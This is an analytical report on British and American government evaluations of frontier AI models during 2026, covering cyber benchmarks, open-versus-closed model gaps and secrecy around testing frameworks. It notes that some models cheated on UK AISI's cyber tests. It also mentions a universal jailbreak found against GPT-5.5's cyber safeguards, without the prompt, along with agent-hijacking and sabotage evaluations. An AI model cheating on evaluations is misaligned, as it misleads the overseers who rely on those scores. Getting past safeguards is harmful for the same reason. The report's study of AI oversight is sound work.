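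Unlike the published evaluation of Mythos Preview, the GPT-5.5 report also covers safeguards, though only against cyber misuse. UK AISI's specialists found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including when the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. The public learned that a widely available model had strong cyber capability and that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the fix. The Trends Report could not have shown both facts about the same model, because its results are anonymous.

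Some skeptics found the similarity between the models reassuring. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, they argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about capability, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards that the institute had reduced for its capability tests. A model able to attack poorly defended networks also still needs someone to direct it at one.

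OpenAI classified GPT-5.5's cyber capability as "High", below its top level, "Critical". A model can reach "Critical" by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Last Ones range had no hardened targets, so results from it could not show whether a model had reached "Critical".

### Capability outgrew the tests

UK AISI's May update also contains its best evidence on the speed of progress. Like the Trends Report, it measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete, but it requires a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

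By February 2026, UK AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, counting from late 2024. This raised the implied yearly increase from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. UK AISI did not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

UK AISI had trouble measuring the models' time horizons. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or longer, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a twentieth of what the institute allowed in its main expert tests. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

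METR's separate data on software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to UK AISI's February figure. The trend is therefore unlikely to be only a product of UK AISI's tasks, although software engineering and hacking overlap.

### Kimi K3 and the week before its weights came out

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23. It was a post-release evaluation of the hosted model, published before Moonshot took the irreversible step of releasing the weights. Moonshot later released them under a custom license, TechInformed reported.

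The Kimi K3 report was the first joint report on a named model since the one on o1 in December 2024, and it was far narrower. The two institutes called it preliminary and used one benchmark and one cyber range. They attributed the small selection of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" but didn't describe the setup. CAISI had run the weights of earlier Chinese models on its own servers, but it couldn't do this with Kimi K3 until Moonshot published the weights.

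### How ExploitBench scores a model

The benchmark was ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University introduced that May. They objected that existing tests often counted a crash as a successful attack. A crash shows that a flaw exists, but exploiting it is much harder.

ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each built on an already repaired flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets both the flawed version and the repair, so it doesn't have to find the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. An attack can earn up to 16 flags: two for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the flaw, and eleven for increasing degrees of control. The highest flag is for arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target.

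Software awards the flags, with no human or AI judge. It runs each attack against untouched copies of V8 and checks the higher flags with new random values each time, so a model can't score by claiming success or memorizing an answer. Each model gets 300 turns, a limit that doesn't penalize expensive or slow models.

The headline score is the percentage of available flags a model captures, not the percentage of flaws it fully exploits. If all 16 flags were available in every task, a model that captured only the five easiest would score 31%. That is how Kimi K3 could score 32% without a full exploit in any of 41 tasks. The strongest models achieved arbitrary code execution in 20 tasks on average. Lee and Brumley had found a similar number, 18, for Mythos Preview.

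### A discrepancy in GLM-5.2's score

The joint report gives GLM-5.2, the Chinese model CAISI had assessed earlier in July, a score of 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI's own report, completed 15 days before the joint one, gave the model 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Neither report explains the difference.

The difference between the two scores could be due to chance. If the later score had a similar standard error to the earlier one, the gap would be about twice the expected random variation. A change in the test setup is at least as plausible. CAISI had used its own version of ExploitBench with a feature called AutoNudge switched on, and the joint report doesn't describe its settings in the same detail. Kimi K3 outscored GLM-5.2 by 8 points on the newer figure or about 11 on the older one.

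### Kimi K3 on The Last Ones

The table shows how results on The Last Ones changed over about three months. A dash means that the published sources give no figure.

| Model | Results published | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | — | 1 or 2 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | — | 6 |
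| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | — | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | — |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, but it completed slightly more steps than Opus 4.6, which had been second only to Mythos Preview in April. By July, four publicly released closed models had also finished the range.

Kimi K3 completed an entire attack on the network range but never fully exploited a flaw in ExploitBench. ExploitBench targets V8, which Google has hardened with several layers of protection. The range, by contrast, has a deliberate route through it and, according to OpenAI's system card, relies on common problems such as unpatched software. These results suggest that Kimi K3 can sometimes work through a badly maintained network but can't yet fully exploit flaws in well-protected software.

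UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards never prevented it from attempting the cyber tasks. They had switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models, so the scores compare the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get each model to do.

CAISI's overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench, whereas the estimates for other models are based on several kinds of task.

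### The same models under British and American tests

UK AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, allows a direct comparison between the two institutes. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro after their release. Its main measure was the average success rate on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The study also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones.

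| Model | UK AISI, narrow tasks | UK AISI, The Last Ones | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 (4 months older) | Level with Opus 4.5 (almost 7 months older) | Cyber level with Opus 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 (5 months older) | Below Sonnet 4.5 (7 months older) | About 8 months behind in all subjects combined |

The British narrow tasks and CAISI's cyber benchmarks both match GLM-5.2 to the same American model. The institutes used different sets of tasks, so each result helps confirm the other. GLM-5.2's less favorable result comes from the British cyber range, a type of test that CAISI's report on the model did not include. GLM-5.2's results therefore depended more on the type of test than on which country ran it.

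UK AISI treated the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

The British estimate of five months for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only cyber, while the American estimate of eight months covers all of CAISI's subjects, so both can be right.

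UK AISI summarized its findings as a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

The cost results differ more sharply. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks. UK AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of American model, since CAISI deliberately excluded expensive ones.

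A business looking for good value would consider a cheap American model, but an attacker's costs depend on the cheapest model that can do the job. A full 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4 Pro. UK AISI based these figures on advertised prices and did not access the open models through their developers' own services, so actual costs may vary.

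### Later reports, to December 2026

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident it disclosed in August 2026. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work.

UK AISI's next major cyber report addressed the biggest weakness of The Last Ones. The institute had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to build harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Both Astra models were publicly available when the report came out, though some of the tests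 may have been run before then.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in a row make a true success rate below 75% unlikely under these conditions. But the test was easier than attacking a real network, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start.

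Even with those faults, this result is more serious than April's, because the models found routes through Zero Energy that the designers had not intended. UK AISI could previously suggest that the models' success depended on a route its own staff had planted. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

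UK AISI updated its study of open-weight models on December 8. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newer model with an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges that have stronger security than the old ones. The two models performed about equally, though neither completed the institute's hardest range. UK AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while both had become more capable. This was a post-release evaluation, as Moonshot had launched the model in October and published its weights in November.

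### Why the institutes publish cyber results alone

UK AISI gives two explanations for covering only cyber, one of which is the pace of change. The institute tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare, and a report that took six months to cover every domain would describe cyber capabilities that newer models had already surpassed.

The other is usefulness to defenders. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Its report on Mythos Preview ends with advice to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. The NCSC can pass such advice on to ordinary businesses, which could do much less with a score for biological knowledge.

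Automatic scoring is probably one reason these reports cover only cyber, though the institutes don't cite it. Software can check whether a model has captured a flag, whereas UK AISI's strongest biology evidence came from a study with human participants. Automatic scoring also helps explain how two governments could publish results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch. However, a model that cheats, as some did in UK AISI's cyber tests, can get credit for a skill it doesn't have. ExploitBench's checks reduce this problem for one type of task.

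None of these reasons explains why a particular report omits the other domains. For Kimi K3, the institutes cited the hosting setup, which may have ruled out long or complex tests. But CAISI had recently measured how GLM-5.2 responded to sensitive biology questions, which requires little more than a way to send prompts. The gap mattered because Moonshot was about to release the weights.

A government that publishes a cyber-only report may have tested other domains too. OpenAI's system card shows that CAISI examined GPT-5.5's biological capabilities before the launch, although CAISI has not published its own report on the model.

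## Evaluations carried out but not published

CAISI's biology test of GPT-5.5 is one of dozens of government evaluations with no public report. According to NIST's May 5, 2026, notice *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

### How much of the testing is public

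By the date of the notice, CAISI and its predecessor had published five reports on named models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, the DeepSeek models of 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is at most one report for every eight evaluations. Only two of the reports, equal to at most 5% of the evaluations, were about American models, and both date from 2024.

These shares are rough because NIST didn't define an evaluation or give the period that its count covers. One evaluation could cover a model, a version of a model, or tests in a single domain. The notice gives the figure right after describing work under agreements with developers, so the count may leave out the Chinese models. The public share is still small on any plausible reading. Counting each of the three DeepSeek models in the 2025 report separately gives seven out of 40, less than a fifth.

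CAISI's reports on Chinese models include American models for comparison. The reports give scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, for example, but only on the subjects CAISI chose for the Chinese model. They don't include what CAISI found when it tested the American models before release.

UK AISI has published more. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but its main reports covered only five of them, excluding results for unnamed models.

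### What the agreements allow

CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and according to NIST, developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI renegotiated the agreements that US AISI signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to align them with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

The notice lists the purposes of the agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements to products, and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition, but does not list informing the public.

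Other agencies can take part in the evaluations through the taskforce on national security testing that US AISI announced in late 2024. The taskforce includes experts from the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Much of the national security establishment may therefore see a CAISI result that the public does not. CAISI's official task is to lead "unclassified" evaluations, but an unclassified result can still be confidential.

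The notice names no risk domain more specific than national security. Johnson's news article *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that CAISI has tested models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for hacking skills and for help with building biological or nuclear weapons. None of the published reports covers nuclear weapons.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. Microsoft will work with CAISI on ways to probe models for unexpected behavior, misuse and failures. It will work with UK AISI to study dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. Microsoft promises to share what it learns, but does not commit to publishing the results for any model.

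### What developers' documents show

Developers have published their own accounts of some of the governments' findings. The fullest is Anthropic's post *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 12, 2025). Both institutes tested several versions of the filters Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. The post reports findings in only one domain, safeguards.

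The institutes had far more access than an ordinary customer. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the filters' internal scores. At critical times, staff on both sides were in contact daily. According to Anthropic, the testers found several kinds of weakness, and one discovery led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing the fault.

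Anthropic's post is good evidence that private testing can change a product, but Anthropic chose what to include, so it is poor evidence of how safe the product was. The post omits the number of weaknesses, the share of attacks that succeeded and the time an attack took. Anthropic credits most findings to "government red-teamers" in general, so readers can't tell which institute made them.

In CAISI's DeepSeek report, published 18 days after the post, Opus 4 was one of the American models that resisted jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's models did. Government testers had spent months helping Anthropic strengthen its protections but had not helped DeepSeek. The American advantage may therefore be partly due to CAISI's own unpublished work.

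System cards are another source, but they vary widely in how much they include. OpenAI's 2026 cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra include some of UK AISI's results, but OpenAI chose which results to publish and how to describe them.

The o1 system card of December 2024 describes the government tests in one sentence, while the institutes' own report covers them in detail. A brief mention in a system card can therefore refer to a large evaluation, and the government may have tested a domain even if the card doesn't mention it.

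News reports describe a few more cases. Forlini (2026) writes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the US government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. CAISI has published no report on either model.

### The reported halt of June 2026

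The executive order on early access to models, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, also sets up a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. It assigns that process to the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rather than to CAISI.

A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. It linked the directive to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the directive. CAISI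 was to continue its evaluations and share the results within the government.

The story also described a bureaucratic dispute, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Security concerns, bureaucratic rivalry or both could have led to the halt, and the public evidence doesn't show which. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the directive, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

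Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

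CAISI published again three weeks after the letter.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1 | CAISI publishes its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 2 | President Trump signs the executive order |
| June 9 | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| July 17 | CAISI publishes its report on GLM-5.2 |
| July 20 | The Commerce Department confirms that CAISI's director is resigning |
| July 23 | CAISI and UK AISI publish their report on Kimi K3 |
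| August 4 | The White House reviews its testing framework with selected companies |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its report on GLM-5.3 |

CAISI published its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 11 weeks apart, but it had earlier gone 20 weeks without a model report, so the gap is not evidence of a halt. The administration may have lifted the pause early, or never applied it to Chinese models. The second explanation fits the record better, since all three later reports are about Chinese models. Budd's letter may have helped, but the reports contain no evidence that it did.

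The reported halt changed little publicly for American models, since CAISI had published no reports on them in the previous year either. It would have turned an existing practice of not publishing into an instruction, which is harder for a later director to reverse.

CAISI also still publishes on methods. As of December 2026, NIST was asking for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift. Outside researchers can use such a guide, but it doesn't include CAISI's findings on particular models.

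### Changes of director

CAISI changed directors during the same months. The Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns in April. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was a former Anthropic researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. A Commerce official quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary.

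The turnover probably made it harder for CAISI to defend its role against larger agencies. But CAISI kept publishing, releasing one report three days before Fall's resignation became public and another three days after.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The June order also called for a voluntary framework for how developers and the government would work together on testing. The White House finished it by the early August deadline but decided not to release it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the order requires the cyber benchmarks to be classified but does not require the government to publish the framework.

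People who attended the White House briefings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it excludes open models and applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed records of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part.

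A White House official confirmed to Reuters that the government had settled the details of the tests, but did not say what measures it would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Because the tests are about hacking, even a released framework might add nothing to public knowledge about biology or autonomy.

The framework's exclusion of open models is consistent with what CAISI has published since July. Its three reports covered models whose developers had released the weights or were about to, so the models would have fallen outside the framework. But the first two reports came out before the framework, so it can't be the formal reason CAISI published them.

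CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the administration had still not released the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that it was still unreleased.

Control over AI policy has moved closer to the intelligence agencies. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). The appointment doesn't determine what CAISI may publish, but intelligence agencies are less used to publishing than a standards agency is.

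### Reasons to keep results private

Publishing some details would help attackers. A report that explains how testers got past a safeguard gives attackers instructions they can use until the developer fixes the problem, and a list of the pathogen questions a model answered correctly could be dangerous for longer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticizes the secret framework, accepts that the government should withhold such information.

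That reason better justifies leaving out details than publishing nothing. UK AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards but did not publish the prompt. It had also published Mythos Preview's hacking scores two months before the reported halt, so the halt could not keep the model's hacking ability secret. Biology is a harder case, because an attacker might use a score alone to choose a model.

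Publishing an evaluation could also expose a developer's commercial secrets. CAISI has tested unannounced models, and a report on one could reveal the company's plans to its competitors. Axios reported that the framework was expected to include rules on intellectual property and nondisclosure. This concern is much weaker once the model is on sale, although details such as the design of a company's filters may stay sensitive.

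The most persuasive argument for keeping evaluations private is that companies might share less if they expected their records to appear in a public report, and testers would then find fewer faults. Anthropic, for example, gave the institutes its own records of known weaknesses, which it had no legal duty to share. But Anthropic and OpenAI continued to work with UK AISI after it began publishing cyber results under their models' names. UK AISI did lose access to new American models in September 2026, but because of a request from the White House. Developers seem to tolerate a public summary as long as the underlying documents stay private.

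According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, CAISI (then US AISI) tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The first results then stayed inside the government for months, which the article attributes to indecision by the Commerce Department's leadership. None of the reasons above explains this delay, because DeepSeek had already published the weights and had no agreement to protect, so neither commercial secrecy nor candor was at stake.

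This account is one official's memory, in an article that argues for more public testing, but the dates are consistent with it. CAISI published no results on R1 until September 30, about eight months after the model's release, and spent part of that time testing newer DeepSeek models. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI took only a week to publish results on Kimi K3, which suggests that publication depends more on a decision to publish than on how long the work takes.

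The same article states that CAISI has found alignment with the Chinese Communist Party "deepening with every new Chinese model". CAISI's published censorship scores, which end in December 2025, don't show this. The article may overstate the public results or refer to private ones, and readers can't tell which.

### Objections to secrecy

The main complaint about the framework is that companies and the public can't follow or judge rules they haven't seen. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision to keep it private "baffling". The Cato Institute argues that definitions such as "covered model" and the evaluation criteria are safe to publish, and that hiding them makes the process less credible. That seems right, since developers need to know which models qualify and an attacker gains almost nothing from the definition.

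Secrecy also affects competition. Large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta attended the August briefing, and smaller developers that the White House didn't invite know less about what the government wants. Critics cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warn that this could give the companies that attended a head start. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a related worry that companies left out won't volunteer for a review they know little about. If they don't, the voluntary system would miss some of the models it is meant to test.

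The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that, under the order, the director of the NSA both helps set the classified standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Publishing the framework alone wouldn't solve this problem. The federation proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently before the agencies decide. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

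Under that proposal, the tests would stay classified. It would make errors less likely, but the public would still not see the results. The only information the federation asks to have published is the criteria for "trusted partners", the organizations that can use a model before its general release.

The agencies' ability to do the work is also in doubt. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. CAISI has more experience with these tests and has published enough of its methods for outsiders to criticize them. If the new process produces worse results than CAISI's, the secrecy will make that hard to discover.

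In June 2026, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security, as Forlini recounts. CAISI has published no evaluation of either model. The government may have had good evidence for its decision, but customers who lost access couldn't examine it. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

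### Whether publication changes what companies do

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The researchers collected 1,120 findings, of which 211 were unfavorable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk.

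For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a concrete step, such as adding a safeguard or changing the model, and publicly credited the evaluation for it. They found a government policy response to 40 of the 211 findings, and only one involved binding action.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a company can fix a fault without announcing it or crediting the people who found it. Anthropic's account of its work with the two governments shows that such fixes happen. The study also mixes government findings with academic ones, and companies may take more notice of a government that has early access to their models.

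The study covers only published findings, so its figures can't show whether publication achieves more than a private report to the developer. Comparing the two would require a record of what governments told developers in private and what the developers did next, and neither government has published one.

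## How the choice of risk domains compares, and what it shows about each mission

Governments test more than they publish, so comparing published reports can only show which domains each institute chose to make public. The table below covers the main reports on specific models and UK AISI's two pooled reports. Readers can use it to check how well each institute's mission predicts its choices.

### The rule for each mark

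The table uses letters rather than yes or no to distinguish tests of what a model can do from tests of what it refuses to do.

- C, capability tested: the report gives a result for how well a model performs in the domain.
- S, safeguards tested: the report gives a result for how well a model resists harmful requests, or an attacker's hidden instructions.
- T, tendency tested: the report gives a result for what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Slanted answers to ordinary questions count.
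- M, mentioned only: the report names the subject as one the institute studies, but gives no result.
- A dash means that the subject is absent.

Cost and adoption aren't forms of model behavior, so that column has "Yes" where a report gives figures.

If an institute tested both capability and refusals in a domain, the cell gets a C, and the refusal test counts in the safeguards column. A capability score that mixes several subjects counts for none of them. The letters don't show why an institute ran a test.

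Biology is hard to classify in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 because two of the tests involve it but neither measures biological capability. GPQA combines biology, physics and chemistry in a single score, so it does not justify a C. The private questions on sensitive biology tested whether the model would answer, not whether its answers were correct. The cell therefore gets an S rather than a plain "yes", which would have suggested that CAISI knew whether the model could help someone make a weapon. CAISI also lists this result among its findings on safeguards and security.

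The autonomy column calls for more caution because the C marks for CAISI's reports on Chinese models stand for software engineering tests. CAISI used these tests to measure quality, whereas the 2024 reports treated similar tests as a sign of risk. Counting only tests of risk would change four of the column's marks to dashes.

| Report | Evaluator, and timing relative to release | Biology, chemistry | Cyber | Autonomy | Safeguards | Agent hijacking | Censorship | Sabotage | Society | Cost, adoption |
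|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unnamed models, May 2024 | UK, after | C | C | C | S | — | — | — | M | — |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), November 2024 | Both, before | C | C | C | S | — | — | — | — | — |
| o1, December 2024 | Both, before | C | C | C | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek R1 to V3.1, September 2025 | US, after | S | C | C | S | S | T | — | — | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and others, November 2025 | UK, mixed | — | — | — | — | — | — | T | — | — |
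| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | US, after | — | C | C | — | — | T | — | — | Yes |
| Trends Report, December 2025 | UK, mixed | C | C | C | S | — | — | T | C | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK, before | — | C | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and others, April 2026 | UK, mixed | — | — | — | — | — | — | T | — | — |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK, before | — | C | — | S | — | — | — | — | — |
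| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | US, after | — | C | C | — | — | — | — | — | Yes |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | US, after | S | C | C | S | S | — | — | — | — |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | UK, after | — | C | — | — | — | — | — | — | Yes |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Both, after | — | C | — | S | — | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK, unclear | — | — | — | — | — | — | T | — | — |
| Mythos 5 and others, October 2026 | UK, after | — | — | — | — | — | — | T | — | — |

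The sabotage column also covers other unsanctioned actions, such as attacks on outsiders. The table omits UK AISI's shorter cyber updates and CAISI's September 2026 report on GLM-5.3, whose title mentions only cyber capabilities.

Cyber has a C in 12 of the 16 rows. The four rows without one are all British tests for sabotage or unsanctioned action.

### Before and after a change of name

When US AISI became CAISI in June 2025, its new tasks included comparing American and foreign systems, tracking the adoption of foreign ones and looking for foreign influence. It still had to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. If the mission determines which domains are evaluated, CAISI's later reports should add censorship, cost and adoption and keep biology and cyber.

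Most of this happened. CAISI's first report on specific models covers censorship, cost and adoption, and every report covers cyber. The exception is biology, which has a C in both 2024 reports but in none since June 2025, although CAISI's mission still names biosecurity.

US AISI began working on agent hijacking before it became CAISI and took on its new mission. According to NIST, US AISI staff described hijacking tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025, five months before the office changed its name. Commerce Secretary Lutnick later told CAISI to search for vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems, which may have given it a reason to use the test on Chinese models.

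The American comparison has a serious flaw because the models changed along with the mission. Both 2024 reports are about American models, and every later one is about Chinese models. The US institute may have added censorship to its reports because of its new tasks, or because it had started publishing on models whose developers must obey Chinese censorship law.

The British change of name is a cleaner test of the mission explanation, because UK AISI kept publishing on American models. The new name and the government's explanation of it emphasized weapons, cyberattacks and crime, so if the mission explanation were right, UK AISI should have covered fewer subjects. Instead, it added sabotage and effects on society within a year. Its reports on named models did become narrower, covering one or two columns each compared with three or four in 2024, but together its publications after the change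 have results in seven columns, up from four.

UK AISI can reconcile this with its mission by treating effects on society as security risks. But a definition of security broad enough to include emotional reliance on chatbots could justify almost any column in the table, so a mission defined that way can't explain why UK AISI chose some and left out others.

### American and Chinese models

CAISI's formal tasks include looking for malign influence in adversaries' systems and studying national security dangers in any system, American or foreign. If this mission explains its choice of risk domains, CAISI should report censorship and adoption results only for Chinese models, but test both American and foreign models for dangerous capabilities.

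The first prediction holds, with a qualification. CAISI also gave its censorship test to American models as a baseline, so each report used the same tests for both countries' models. The difference is in which models the reports are about, and CAISI has published no report about an American model that would show whether it includes censorship there too.

The second prediction is hard to check for the same reason, but two CAISI evaluations offer some evidence. CAISI examined GPT-5.5's biological capabilities before the model launched in April 2026, so it had a way to test biology. Yet its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested that same month, has no biology results. Either CAISI did not run the tests on the Chinese model or it kept the results private. Its mission gives no reason to treat the two models differently.

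UK AISI has published sabotage results only for American models, while its own report on Chinese models covers cyber and cost. Its mission doesn't distinguish between American and Chinese models, so mission alone doesn't explain the difference. Lack of access can't explain it either, because anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

The main reason seems to be that UK AISI chose the domain first and then looked for models. It says it picked GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because they were candidates to lead open-weight models in cyber capability. An institute can therefore cover two countries' models differently without being told to. Some of the differences in CAISI's coverage may have equally practical causes, although such causes are a poor explanation for its test of Communist Party talking points.

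### One model, two institutes

CAISI and UK AISI have each published their own results on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so their reports can be compared without differences between models affecting the comparison. Competition is part of CAISI's mission but not UK AISI's. If mission explains what each institute reports, CAISI's reports on these models should cover cost and UK AISI's should not.

That prediction fails, because both institutes published costs for V4 Pro and CAISI published none for GLM-5.2. Each institute's mission had more effect on how it used cost figures than on whether it published them. CAISI compared V4 Pro with a cheap American model, as a customer might, while UK AISI treated cost as a limit on attackers.

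Coverage of GLM-5.2 differs more, with five columns in the American report and only cyber and cost in the British one. Safeguards, hijacking and biological misuse are all security subjects, so testing them would have fit UK AISI's mission as well as it fit CAISI's. The British study was narrower because it addressed only how far open-weight models lag in cyber.

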